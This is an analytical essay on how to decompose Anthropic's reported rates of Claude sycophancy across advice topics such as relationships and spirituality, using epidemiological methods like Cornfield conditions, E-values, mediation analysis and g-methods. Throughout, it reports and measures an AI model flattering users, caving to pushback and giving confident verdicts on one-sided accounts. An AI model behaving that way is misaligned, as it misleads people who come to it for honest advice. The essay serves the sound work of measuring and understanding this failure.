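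Spirituality is a good check because it has the most sycophancy but not the most pushback. Users pushed back most in relationship conversations, at 21%, so the pushback rate for spirituality can be no higher than that, and its expected sycophancy rate can be no higher than 10.9%. Its observed rate of 38% is at least 3.5 times that. ThePrint puts spirituality at under 5% of advice conversations, a third as many as relationships. If its share is 4%, the seven domains other than spirituality and relationships have an average sycophancy rate of about 5%. If only pushback mattered, every domain's rate would fall between 9%, with no pushback, and 10.9%, with as much pushback as in relationship conversations, but the observed rates are spread much more widely.

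### Does the topic explain the effect of pushback?

The same test can also show whether topic explains the link between pushback and sycophancy. Claude is sycophantic twice as often in conversations with pushback as in those without it, perhaps only because more of the conversations with pushback are about relationships, where Claude is more sycophantic anyway.

Relationships make up about 16% of the conversations with pushback and 11% of those without, a difference of 4.8 points. Multiplying that difference by the 18-point gap in rates between relationships and all other topics gives 0.9 points, so the mix of topics explains less than 1 of the 9 points associated with pushback. Treating spirituality as a separate topic, and assuming the highest possible rate of pushback there, raises this to about 1.5 points.

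So pushback and relationship topics each go with more sycophancy, and neither association is mainly a by-product of the other. Anthropic was right that pushback is more common in relationship conversations and that Claude is more sycophantic when it occurs. But two true statements of this kind do not add up to an explanation of the gap unless both differences are large, and here the difference in frequency is small. (The unpublished rates within the other domains could change the 0.9 points somewhat, since they may differ from one another in ways that a comparison of relationships with everything else hides.)

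### Cornfield's condition

Analysts can run a version of this test on a factor that nobody has measured, which is useful for one-sided framing. The method comes from the 1950s debate over smoking. Smokers developed lung cancer much more often than non-smokers, but the statistician R. A. Fisher thought that smoking might not be the cause, because some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Researchers could not measure this supposed genetic factor, so they could not adjust for it.

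In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, describes the possibility of such a factor as the objection they found hardest to deal with. Smokers had about 9 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times, so the factor would have to be correspondingly more common among smokers. Cornfield's team argued that nobody could name a plausible candidate and that the odds of ever finding one seemed very small.

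Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, give the exact condition. Suppose that an outcome is R times as common in one group as in another, and that a single yes-or-no factor fully explains this. Then

- the factor must be at least R times as common in the first group as in the second, and
- the outcome must be at least R times as common where the factor is present as where it is absent.

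The reason is visible in the crude-rate formula. If a trigger fully explains the gap between two domains, then s1 and s0 are the same in both, and the domains differ only in trigger frequency. Writing p and q for the two frequencies, the ratio of their crude rates is

R = [s0 + p × (s1 − s0)] ÷ [s0 + q × (s1 − s0)].

Both crude rates lie between s0 and s1, so their ratio, R, cannot be more than s1 ÷ s0. R also cannot be more than p ÷ q. It equals p ÷ q if s0 is zero, and any sycophancy without the trigger adds the same amount to its numerator and denominator, which brings R closer to 1.

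For relationships, R is about 3.7, or between about 3.2 and 4.2 allowing for rounding. Pushback is only 1.4 times as common in relationship conversations as elsewhere, and sycophancy is only twice as common with pushback as without it. Both ratios are below R, so more frequent pushback can't explain the high rate on its own. Even if all sycophancy came from pushback, and Claude responded to pushback the same way on every topic, the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations would be only 1.4 times the rate elsewhere, or about 9.5%. Using the published rates of sycophancy with and without pushback, it would be only 1.05 times the rate elsewhere.

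Cornfield and colleagues were worried about a common cause, a factor that influences both smoking and cancer. Pushback may not be a common cause, because people may argue because the subject is their relationship. The limit applies either way, since, as Ding and VanderWeele point out, the condition also holds as a statement about associations, without any causal framework.

There is a version for differences too. When a yes-or-no factor fully explains a gap, the gap equals the difference in the factor's frequency multiplied by the difference the factor makes to the outcome. This is the product used above for pushback, 0.06 × 0.09. According to Ding and VanderWeele, Cornfield and his coauthors included this equation in their 1959 paper but did not appreciate its significance. Neither difference can exceed 1, so each must be at least as large as the gap, and the larger must be at least the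 square root of the gap. For a gap of 18 points, each difference must therefore be at least 18 points, and the larger at least about 43. The differences for pushback are 6 and 9 points.

A factor that meets the condition is still only a candidate explanation. In one study from 1958, smokers died of coronary artery disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. Another study found that bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers. Bad temper therefore passed the first half of the test, but that does not mean it caused the deaths, because it would also have had to raise the death rate enough to account for the difference.

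### The E-value

Meeting both minimums exactly is not enough either. Suppose that a trigger is a times as common in one domain as in another, and that it multiplies the rate of sycophancy by b. The ratio it produces is largest when every conversation in the first domain contains it, and in that case the ratio is

a × b ÷ (a + b − 1).

If a and b are both 3.7, this is about 2.1, well short of 3.7. A trigger that barely meets one minimum can explain the gap only if the other number is very large.

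In 2017 VanderWeele and Ding proposed a summary of this trade-off called the E-value. It is the smallest value that would be enough if a and b were equal. Setting the expression above equal to R and solving gives

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For relationships, this is 3.67 + √(3.67 × 2.67), or about 6.8. An unmeasured trigger could explain the whole gap if it were 6.8 times as common in relationship conversations as elsewhere and multiplied the rate of sycophancy by 6.8. If either factor were smaller, the other would have to be larger. Pushback is 1.4 times as common in relationship conversations and doubles the rate of sycophancy, so by the formula it could explain at most a 1.17-fold gap.

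The E-value depends only on R, so it doesn't show whether a trigger that strong exists, and judging whether 6.8 is large takes some knowledge of the subject. It also assumes that every relationship conversation contains the trigger. If fewer did, the same two ratios would explain less. And it accounts only for missing factors, not for classifier errors that are more common in one domain than another. If the classifier mistook sympathy for sycophancy more often in relationship conversations, R itself would be wrong.

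### Could one-sided framing explain the gap?

One-sided framing is a much better candidate explanation than pushback. Anthropic mentions it as part of the problem but did not publish how often it occurs. By Cornfield's condition, it could explain the whole gap only if it were at least 3.7 times as common in relationship conversations as elsewhere and made sycophancy at least 3.7 times as likely.

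The requirement about frequency is easy to believe. People who ask for relationship advice nearly always describe someone who isn't there to give their own account. Suppose 90% of relationship conversations contain one-sided framing. Health and personal finance make up about 43% of the conversations in the other domains, and many questions about a symptom or credit card debt don't involve anyone else. But career conversations make up another 30%, and plenty of people ask for career advice because of a boss or colleague. Parenting and legal questions often involve a dispute too. It would be surprising if fewer than 10% of these other conversations were one-sided, and 20% or more is quite possible.

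How large the effect must be depends heavily on that number. The table gives the sycophancy rates needed for one-sided framing to explain the entire gap, if such framing occurs in 90% of relationship conversations.

| One-sided framing in other domains | Rate needed with it | Rate needed without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.1% | 5.7% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 6.0 |
| 15% | 27.4% | 3.2% | 8.6 |
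| 20% | 27.6% | 1.6% | 17 |
| 25% | impossible | impossible | – |

If one-sided framing occurs in 10% of the other conversations, it has to make Claude 6 times as likely to be sycophantic to explain the high rate in relationship advice. That effect is strong, three times the ratio for pushback, but not absurd. If the framing occurs in 20% of them, Claude would have to be sycophantic in fewer than 2% of conversations without it. This is hard to accept, because people also ask Claude to praise their writing and confirm their plans to quit their jobs. At 25%, no effect is strong enough, because the framing is less than 3.7 times as common in relationship conversations as in the others.

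If one-sided framing occurs in 90% of relationship conversations and 20% of others, and makes sycophancy 4 times as likely, it explains about 9 points of the 18-point gap. So one-sided framing probably explains a substantial part of the gap. It could conceivably explain all of it, but only if it were rare in the other domains and made sycophancy much more likely wherever it occurred.

Some outside evidence supports a strong effect, but none of it establishes the effect's size. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots giving interpersonal advice were far more agreeable than humans and affirmed users' behavior even when it was harmful or illegal. But the study compared chatbots with people, not one-sided accounts with balanced ones. Guyot (2026), in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils de vie*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge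 that their assistants can inflame tensions by giving overly categorical advice, but this does not help to estimate a ratio.

Part of the effect may also come from how sycophancy is defined. Anthropic counts overconfident verdicts on one-sided accounts as sycophancy, and Claude can only give one after hearing a one-sided account. A comparison of conversations with and without one-sided framing would therefore show a large difference in sycophancy even if Claude were equally inclined to please the user in both. The difference would be real, since a confident verdict on an absent partner is bad advice, but not all of it would reflect how much the framing increases that inclination.

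Conversation length may also help explain the high rate. Relationship conversations average 22 turns, which gives Claude more chances to be sycophantic at least once. The only other average available is for parenting, at under 7 turns. If the other domains all averaged 7 turns and every turn carried the same small risk, a sycophancy rate of 6.8% over 7 turns would become about 20% over 22, which would explain most of the gap. This calculation is crude, because sycophancy in one turn makes it more likely in the next, and the other domains may have longer conversations than parenting does. Length affects the pushback figures too. Parenting's 7.9% would become about 23% over 22 turns, slightly more than the 21% in relationship conversations, so people asking about relationships may not push back more often per turn than people asking about parenting.

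These explanations do little to explain the rate in spirituality, which is the highest of all. ThePrint quotes Anthropic's explanation that when users ask for astrological or tarot readings, Claude sometimes makes the predictions they would like to hear "by playing the character of fortune teller". This can happen when a user simply asks for a reading, without arguing or complaining about anyone.

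## Is the trigger a confounder, or part of how the topic has its effect?

Users push back more often about relationships than about other subjects. The subject may provoke them, so someone who would accept advice about a pension might dispute advice about a partner. Or relationship questions may attract people who would argue about any subject. Anthropic's percentages fit both explanations, but each explanation requires a different calculation. If the subject provokes the pushback, adjusting for pushback removes part of the subject's effect.

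### Paths from topic to sycophancy

Epidemiologists draw such explanations as diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If the subject provokes the argument, two paths lead from topic to sycophancy:

- topic → pushback → sycophancy
- topic → sycophancy

Pushback is then a mediator, a factor through which one thing affects another. The second path covers every other way the topic has an effect, including through mediators left out of the diagram, such as one-sided framing. The two paths together make up the topic's total effect.

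A confounder is a common cause of the two things compared, which can create or distort an association between them. Distress could be one. People in the middle of a separation are more likely to ask about relationships, and Claude may go easier on anyone who sounds upset:

- topic ← distress → sycophancy

The topic does nothing to cause sycophancy along this path, but the two still occur together. Distress may also make people argue, which adds a longer path of the same kind:

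- topic ← distress → pushback → sycophancy

A habit of arguing could take the place of distress here, if people with that habit ask about relationships more than others do. In either case the confounder is the user's state or character, and pushback only passes on its influence. For pushback itself to be the confounder, it would have to influence the topic, and users normally choose a subject before there is any answer to dispute. (There is one loophole. Anthropic files each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a long argument about a brother-in-law could turn a conversation about a loan into one about relationships.)

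All these paths can exist at once, and a cross-tabulation of topic, pushback and sycophancy cannot show how much of the extra pushback comes from each. Following the same users across topics would be more informative, because it would show whether people who push back on advice about their marriages also push back on tax advice. If they accept the tax advice, the topic is causing the pushback. Anthropic's advice study doesn't allow this comparison because the company filtered its sample for unique users. Anthropic also acknowledges that transcripts reveal little about why people seek guidance.

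Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator also depends on the question. Pushback mediates the effect of topic, but topic confounds the effect of pushback, because it influences both how much users argue and how Claude responds. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of animals and childhood diarrhea in western Kenya, points out that whenever one exposure confounds the effect of a second, the second mediates the effect of the first. A single regression containing both topic and pushback is therefore suitable for estimating the effect of pushback, but not the total effect of topic.

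### What happens when an analyst adjusts for a mediator

Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment bias. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defined it as controlling for a mediator, a variable on the path from exposure to outcome. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that it can make effects look larger or reverse their sign, although many researchers have since 2009 assumed that it only makes them look smaller. Controlling for the mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. If that part has the same sign as the rest of the effect, the estimate shrinks. If the signs are opposite, the estimate is exaggerated, or reversed when the mediated part is the larger of the two.

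In a simulation of education and breast cancer, educated women smoked less, which lowered their risk, but other consequences of education raised it. Overall, their risk was 2 percentage points higher than that of other women. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points, because it removed the protective effect of smoking less.

In the invented domains A and B, users push back in 60% and 10% of conversations, respectively. The crude rate of sycophancy is 3.8 points higher in A than in B, but after standardizing both domains to 35% pushback, it is 5.45 points lower in A. If the subject of A provokes the extra pushback, and the users don't otherwise differ, then 3.8 points is the total effect of asking about A instead of B. The standardized figure is the difference we would see if users pushed back equally often in both domains. If A instead attracts people who are already argumentative,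 the subject doesn't cause the extra pushback, and the crude gap overstates its effect.

### Choosing what to hold equal

Race and wages in the United States have a similar structure. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) works through the alternatives with real data. Black men in a national survey earned about a third less per hour than white men (a difference of −0.41 in log wages). Earlier research had found that most of the gap disappeared after controlling for youth test scores, which suggested that better education could close it. But that research had not adjusted for childhood family circumstances, which affect both test scores and later wages.

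Jackson and VanderWeele estimated how the gap would change if black men had the same distribution of childhood circumstances as white men, the same distribution of test scores, or both.

| What becomes equal | Wage gap before | Wage gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
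| Both | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores only | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The second row comes from ordinary mediation analysis. It starts from a smaller gap because it compares only men who grew up in similar circumstances, and it does not remove any difference in test scores that comes from those circumstances. The last row is the new calculation, which uses childhood circumstances to estimate how much test scores themselves matter, then equalizes only the scores and leaves the circumstances as they are.

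In advice conversations, distress could correspond to childhood circumstances and pushback to test scores. A lab might want to know how much sycophancy would remain if people asking about relationships were just as upset but pushed back no more than anyone else. The calculation in the last row answers this. The lab would still have to measure distress, because otherwise it would attribute the separate effect of distress to pushback. To estimate the total effect of the topic, the lab should adjust for distress but not for pushback.

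### Differential exposure and differential susceptibility

As a mediator, pushback can produce a gap between topics in two ways. Diderichsen, Hallqvist and Whitehead (2018), in *Differential vulnerability and susceptibility*, describe both for health inequalities. A cause of disease may be more common in one social group than another (differential exposure), or it may do more harm in one group than another (differential susceptibility).

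Alcohol is the main example. In many countries, poorer groups die more often from alcohol-related conditions, although heavy drinking is more common among richer groups. If differential exposure explained these deaths, they would be more common among richer groups. A Danish study compared men who had more than 28 drinks a week with men who had 14 or fewer. Among well-educated men, the heavy drinkers had 577 more cases of alcohol-related disease per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). Among men with little education, they had 866 more, so the effect was larger by 289 cases (95% confidence interval 123 to 457).

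Many researchers call this second mechanism "vulnerability", but Diderichsen and colleagues avoid the word because other fields use it more broadly. In environmental science and bioethics, it often covers exposure to a hazard, the effect of the hazard, and the capacity to cope with it. A group could then count as vulnerable just because it is exposed to the hazard more often, whereas the framework is meant to separate how often exposure occurs from how large its effect is.

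Their term also differs slightly from susceptibility as used for sycophancy, where it means s1, the rate of the behavior among conversations with the trigger. Differential susceptibility compares the effect of the trigger, s1 − s0, between groups. Groups can differ in s1 without differing in this effect. Suppose pushback adds 9 points of sycophancy on every topic. To match the published overall rates, s1 must then be about 32% in relationship conversations and 14.5% elsewhere. Claude would give way to pushback far more often in relationship conversations, but there would be no differential susceptibility, because s0, the rate without pushback, would be higher there by the same amount.

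### The four-way decomposition

Separating the two mechanisms numerically is awkward when both are present, since each changes the size of the other. Diderichsen and colleagues recommend a solution by Tyler VanderWeele, which splits the effect of a group on an outcome into four parts. With domain B as the reference, let d be the difference between the effects of pushback in the two domains:

d = (s1A − s0A) − (s1B − s0B) = (20 − 5) − (30 − 8) = −7 points.

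The four parts of the gap between A and B are then as follows.

| Part | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | s0A − s0B = 5 − 8 | −3.0 |
| Reference interaction | pB × d = 0.10 × (−7) | −0.7 |
| Mediated interaction | (pA − pB) × d = 0.50 × (−7) | −3.5 |
| Pure indirect effect | (pA − pB) × (s1B − s0B) = 0.50 × 22 | +11.0 |
| Total | | +3.8 |

The controlled direct effect is the gap that would remain if nobody pushed back. It depends only on the baseline rates, and A's is 3 points lower.

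The reference interaction is the difference between A and B in the effect of pushback, multiplied by the share of B's conversations that contain pushback. Pushback raises the sycophancy rate by 7 points less in A than in B. Even if only 10% of A's conversations contained pushback, the smaller effect would lower A's rate by another 0.7 points.

The mediated interaction is the same 7 points multiplied by the extra pushback in A. Users push back in an additional 50% of conversations there, and the smaller effect in those conversations lowers A's rate by 3.5 points.

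The pure indirect effect is what the extra pushback would add if pushback had the same effect as it does in B. Pushback in an additional 50% of conversations, at 22 points each, would add 11 points. This is by far the largest part and the only positive one.

The arithmetic overlaps with Kitagawa's. Her three-part version with B as the reference gave 11, −3.7 and −3.5 points, and the four-way version only splits the −3.7 into −3.0 and −0.7. In both methods, the parts depend on which domain is the reference. VanderWeele goes further by stating the conditions under which the four numbers are causal effects.

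#### Why the shares overlap

In Diderichsen and colleagues' framework, differential exposure is the mediated interaction plus the pure indirect effect, which is +7.5 points for A and B. Differential susceptibility is the reference interaction plus the mediated interaction, which is −4.2 points. Adding these to the controlled direct effect of −3.0 points gives 0.3 points instead of 3.8, because the −3.5 points of mediated interaction are counted twice.

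It belongs in both because it disappears if pushback is equally common in A and B or has the same effect in each. Cutting pushback in A from 60% to 10%, while keeping A's sycophancy rates with and without pushback unchanged, lowers its overall rate from 14% to 6.5%, a fall of 7.5 points. Giving pushback in A the same 22-point effect as in B, without making it rarer, raises A's rate to 18.2%, an increase of 4.2 points. If these effects simply added, making both changes would lower the rate by 3.3 points. It actually falls by 6.8 points, to 7.2%, because the larger effect now applies to far fewer conversations.

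*Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?* applies the same distinction to a farming program in India. Some women may take part more often, some may benefit more from taking part, and some of the resulting inequality may arise only when both differences are present.

Shares are easier to interpret when every part has the same sign. Diderichsen and colleagues invent a case where heart disease affects 1,000 in 100,000 poor people and 500 in 100,000 rich people, while 20% of the poor and 8% of the rich smoke. Smoking triples the risk in both groups. The 500 extra cases divide into 283.3 of controlled direct effect, 45.3 of reference interaction, 68.0 of mediated interaction and 103.4 of pure indirect effect. Differential exposure accounts for 34% of the inequality and differential susceptibility for 23%. Adding the 57% that does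 not involve smoking gives 114%, because the mediated interaction is counted in both exposure and susceptibility.

There is differential susceptibility in this example even though smoking triples the risk for everybody. Tripling a high risk adds more cases than tripling a low one, and the decomposition counts added cases. The same thing would happen with relationship advice if pushback doubled the rate of sycophancy on every topic. To match overall rates of 25% and 6.8%, the rate without pushback would have to be about 20.7% in relationship conversations and 5.9% elsewhere. The gap of 18.2 points then divides into

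- controlled direct effect: 14.7 points
- reference interaction: 2.2 points
- mediated interaction: 0.9 points
- pure indirect effect: 0.4 points.

Only the last two, which total about 1.2 points before rounding, depend on users pushing back more often about relationships. So it makes little difference to this comparison whether the extra pushback comes from the subject or from the kind of person who asks about it. The distinction would matter much more for one-sided framing, which probably explains more of the gap and comes largely from the subject. Adjusting for one-sided framing would remove much of what makes relationship advice difficult.

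### A full application: education and diabetes

*Education and incident type 2 diabetes* (Mathisen, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) applied these ideas to 53,159 Danish men and women, who were aged 50 to 64 at the start and were followed for an average of 14.7 years. People with little education had 454 more new cases of diabetes per 100,000 person-years than people with higher education. They were also about twice as likely to be obese (19% against 9%), and obesity was associated with a larger increase in diabetes among them than among people with higher education.

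| Source of the extra cases | Cases per 100,000 person-years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differential exposure to overweight and obesity | 168 | 37% |
| Differential susceptibility | 41 | 9% |
| All other pathways | 246 | 54% |

The researchers also tried two conventional methods, which gave larger shares for both mechanisms. For exposure, they compared the gap in diabetes before and after adjusting for body weight. The gap fell from 455 cases to 250, so weight appeared to explain 45% of it instead of 37%. This method works in a linear model when weight has the same effect in every educational group, but here the effect differed. The regression used an average effect for obesity of 1,897 extra cases, whereas the effect among the highly educated was 1,580. The exposure estimate therefore included the part that also depends on susceptibility. That part was 9%, and adding it to the 37% gives 46%,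 close to the conventional estimate of 45%.

The conventional method put susceptibility's share at between 13% and 19%. The higher figure comes from people who were obese and had little education. They had 2,152 more cases than highly educated people of normal weight, and 401 of these (19%) were beyond what obesity and low education would add separately. That 19% is a share of the extra disease in this group only. Most people with little education were not obese, so the share of the whole educational gap is smaller.

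The 9% also reflects a narrow definition. Mathisen and colleagues used an earlier three-part version of VanderWeele's method and counted only the mediated interaction as differential susceptibility, which left the reference interaction among "other pathways". Their published rates allow a rough estimate of the missing part. Among the highly educated, 39% were overweight and 9% obese. The additional effects of these conditions in people with little education were 99 and 401 cases, so the reference interaction is about

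0.39 × 99 + 0.094 × 401 = 76 cases.

Together with the 41, this makes about 117 cases, or 26% of the gap. On the same data, differential susceptibility is nearly three times as large under Diderichsen and colleagues' definition. A lab that published such a share for sycophancy would have to state which parts it included.

### What a chat log would have to satisfy

The arithmetic works for any cross-tabulation, but the four parts are causal effects only if four conditions hold. For topic, pushback and sycophancy they are:

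1. Nothing unmeasured influences both the topic and sycophancy.
2. Among conversations on the same topic, nothing unmeasured influences both pushback and sycophancy.
3. Nothing unmeasured influences both the topic and pushback.
4. Nothing that influences both pushback and sycophancy is itself a result of the topic.

Distress could violate the first three conditions. An analyst might use a classifier to label it, but the label would capture only the distress that users put into words. The second condition could also fail because a poor answer from the model can provoke the pushback.

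The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, and better labels would not help. For example, if the topic makes conversations longer, each extra turn is another chance for both pushback and sycophancy. Length is then both a result of the topic and a common cause of pushback and sycophancy. Adjusting for length removes part of the topic's effect, but not adjusting for it leaves the effect of pushback confounded. One-sided framing creates the same problem.

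Mathisen and colleagues had this problem with exercise, diet and smoking, which depend on education and affect both weight and diabetes. They thought at least two of the four conditions probably failed in their study. They left these habits out of the main analysis and included them in a second one, which gave similar results, though both mechanisms looked somewhat stronger. They warned that the truth need not lie between the two sets of estimates, since both could be biased in the same direction.

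The controlled direct effect requires only the first two conditions, because it sets pushback to zero everywhere and therefore doesn't depend on why users push back. Subtracting it from the total effect gives the part that involves pushback in any way. For A and B, that part is 3.8 − (−3.0) = 6.8 points, which the subtraction doesn't divide between exposure and susceptibility.

Another option is to explain the observed gap between topics without estimating the topic's causal effect. Yu and Elwert (2023) take this approach to gaps between groups of people in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, whatever the reason people belong to each group. It suits chat logs because it is hard to say what it would mean for the same conversation to have had a different topic. Their method requires the effect of the trigger to be unconfounded within each group, but does not require the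 effect of group membership to be unconfounded.

Yu and Elwert also object to the idea that exposure and susceptibility are the only two mechanisms, and cite Diderichsen and colleagues as an example of this view. They describe a third, called selection, in which a trigger is equally common in two groups and has the same average effect in both, but in one group occurs more often in the cases where its effect is largest.

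Two hypothetical topics have 1,000 conversations each. In half of the conversations on each topic, the question has no clear answer, and pushback raises the chance of sycophancy by 40 percentage points. In the other half, the facts are plain, and pushback has no effect. Users push back in 200 conversations on each topic. On the first topic, they push back equally often in both halves, which produces 40 extra sycophantic conversations. On the second, they push back only when the question has no clear answer, which produces 80.

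The second topic's sycophancy rate is 4 points higher as a result. If the baseline rates are equal, pushback will appear in a cross-tabulation to add 20 points to the sycophancy rate on the first topic and 40 on the second. The model will seem to give way more readily on the second topic, although it responds in the same way to the same kind of dispute on both. The real difference is in which advice users choose to dispute, and to find it the analyst would also need to label whether each question had a clear answer.

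## What can go wrong when conditional rates are computed from chat logs?

Anthropic could fill the gaps in its relationship figures by publishing each domain's sycophancy rates with and without pushback. Even those rates could misrepresent how the model responds to pushback, partly because users push back on something the model has already said.

### Frank answers draw pushback

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. These challenges were unusually clear. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% drew pushback, so mild disagreement may provoke little more pushback than agreement does. But a model that disagrees openly will probably face more arguments than one that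 rarely disagrees.

Suppose two models each handle 1,000 conversations in which the user's plan deserves criticism. With either model, users dispute 30% of the criticisms, and the model concedes a quarter of the disputes.

| Invented example | Frank model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Criticizes the plan | 800 | 200 |
| Praises it instead | 200 | 800 |
| Criticisms disputed | 240 | 60 |
| Disputes in which the model gives way | 60 | 15 |
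| Sycophantic in total | 260 (26%) | 815 (81.5%) |
| Sycophancy with pushback (s1) | 25% | 25% |
| Sycophancy without pushback (s0) | 26.3% | 85.1% |

The two models are equally susceptible to pushback, although one is sycophantic roughly three times as often as the other. Most of the more sycophantic model's failures happen in its first answer, and users don't dispute those answers because they wanted to hear them.

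Comparing s1 with s0 is also misleading. For the frank model, disputes turned 60 honest conversations into sycophantic ones, yet pushback appears to make no difference (25% against 26.3%). For the flattering model, pushback appears to prevent sycophancy. Kitagawa's decomposition would also attribute 5.5 points of the 55.5-point gap to a difference in pushback frequency, even though users of both models dispute criticism equally often.

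This is a selection effect. Restricting the analysis to conversations with pushback keeps only those in which the model was frank at first, and the flattering model was frank in far fewer. Those few may also be easier cases. Suppose the flattering model criticizes only the 200 plans with the plainest faults, and both models give way in 10% of disputes about these plans and 30% of disputes about the rest. The flattering model then gives way in 6 of its 60 disputes, or 10%. The frank model gives way in 6 of 60 disputes about the plainest faults and 54 of 180 about the rest, or 25% overall. It looks two and a half times as susceptible, although both models give way at the same rate in each kind of dispute.

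IARC's *Confounding* describes a similar problem in epidemiological studies of workplaces, called healthy worker survivor bias. Workers who tolerate a hazard stay in the job and accumulate more exposure, while those it harms tend to leave. Leaving therefore results from earlier exposure, reduces later exposure, and is a sign of poor health. Similarly, pushback in a conversation results from the model's first answer and influences its next one.

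Adjusting for pushback, like adjusting for any mediator, removes part of the effect of what came before it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the adjustment can also create a spurious association. This can happen here because conversations that reach the same point by different routes differ in other ways.

### G-methods

Starting in the 1980s, the epidemiologist James Robins developed a family of solutions called g-methods (g for "generalized"). They let the intermediate variable vary as it would under each course of action, instead of holding it fixed. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, demonstrate this with an invented cohort of 15,000 people who may receive an exposure at two times. Some people develop a health condition between those times, and the first exposure makes the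 condition less common. If nobody were ever exposed, 66% of the cohort would have the outcome, compared with 48% if everybody were exposed both times.

| | Never exposed | Exposed both times |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the condition | 90% | 80% |
| Risk without it | 30% | 40% |
| Share with the condition after this first exposure status | 60% | 20% |

Ordinary standardization gives both groups the same share of people with the condition, the overall 48%. The result is a risk of 59% for each group, so the exposure appears to do nothing. The g-formula uses the share that each first exposure status actually produces:

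- never exposed: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%
- exposed both times: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

Both answers are correct.

The same reasoning applies to the frank and flattering models. Let c be the share of plans that a model criticizes, d the share of criticisms that users dispute, and k the share of disputes in which the model gives way. Then

sycophancy rate = (1 − c) + c × d × k.

For the frank model this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 26%, and for the flattering model it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 81.5%. The number of disputes now changes with the model's frankness, as it would in reality. If the flattering model never gave way to pushback, its sycophancy rate would fall only to 80%.

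To use this formula, an analyst must label, in order, whether the first answer was frank, whether the user disputed it, and what the model did next. With only a single label for the whole conversation, the analyst cannot tell whether the model flattered the user before the dispute or gave in after it.

Naimi (2016) describes two other g-methods. One weights the observations to create an artificial population in which exposure no longer depends on the measured confounders, and the other estimates the effect of each exposure in a sequence. Both need broadly the same kind of data and cannot correct for unrecorded causes. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a deliberately rude chatbot talking with a therapist, who calms the conversation down, and with an internet troll, who makes it worse. Each person's temperament influences both what the chatbot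 does next and how the conversation ends, but a transcript records temperament only indirectly.

Replaying the conversation with a different first answer does not fully solve this either. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) edits a model's earlier replies but keeps the user's messages unchanged, and acknowledges that a real user might have responded differently to the edited replies.

### A criterion that can fail only after a challenge

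Anthropic's sycophancy classifier checks, among other criteria, whether Claude maintains its positions when challenged. Claude can fail this criterion only if somebody challenges it, so conversations with pushback can count as sycophantic for one more reason than conversations without it.

This alone could produce the difference Anthropic reported between conversations with pushback (18%) and those without (9%). Suppose Claude fails the other criteria, such as giving proportionate praise, in 9% of conversations whether or not users push back. If it also drops its position in about 10% of the remaining conversations with pushback, the rate for conversations with pushback rises to 18%, even though Claude is no more inclined to flatter in them.

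As with overconfident verdicts on one-sided stories, the extra failures are real but weak evidence that the trigger makes Claude more eager to please. Scoring the criteria separately solves this. Praise and frankness can be compared between conversations with and without pushback, while surrender should have its own rate per challenge. For surrender alone, s0 is zero by definition, so the crude rate is p × s1.

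Users are also sometimes right to push back. Huang had a language model judge whether the assistant's challenges were correct. Users pushed back against 19.3% of the correct ones and 23.8% of the incorrect ones, which included unwarranted objections and refusals. Combined with the overall rate of 20.5%, these figures imply that about three in ten instances of pushback followed a challenge the assistant should not have made. An assistant that gives way in those cases is correcting a mistake, so a classifier that counts every change of position as sycophantic would overstate sycophancy, especially in domains where the model makes more mistakes. The classifier therefore also needs to label whether the user had a good reason to push back.

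### When "pushback" means different things

With a yes-or-no label for pushback, a mild doubt and an hour of angry argument count as the same exposure. Cancer studies can have the same problem with smoking. IARC points out that recording only whether people ever smoked controls poorly for smoking, because it ignores how much they smoked, for how long, and whether they stopped.

In its relationship data, Anthropic found that users sometimes pushed back by criticizing Claude's initial assessment and sometimes by supplying "a flood of one-sided detail". The second kind of pushback is also one-sided framing, so the two triggers overlap. In other settings, "pushback" is defined even more broadly. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, uses a classifier that counts corrections, rejections and reports that the code failed. It also counts changes to the requirements partway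 through, which may not involve any disagreement. A susceptibility computed from coding sessions with this label is weak evidence of how a model responds to pushback when giving advice on a marriage.

The number of objections matters as well as their kind. If a model gives way to each objection independently with a probability of 10%, it will give way at least once in 10% of conversations with one objection and in 41% of conversations with five. Relationship conversations are long, averaging 22 turns, so the ones with pushback may contain more objections than those in other domains. Claude's s1 could then be higher for relationships even if Claude were equally likely to give way to each objection in every domain.

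Analysts can account for repeated objections by looking only at the model's response to the first one. To account for differences in the strength of pushback, they can label a few types of pushback and either compare domains within each type or standardize the domains to the same mix of types. The types should plausibly affect the model differently, and controlled tests of different wordings can help analysts choose them.

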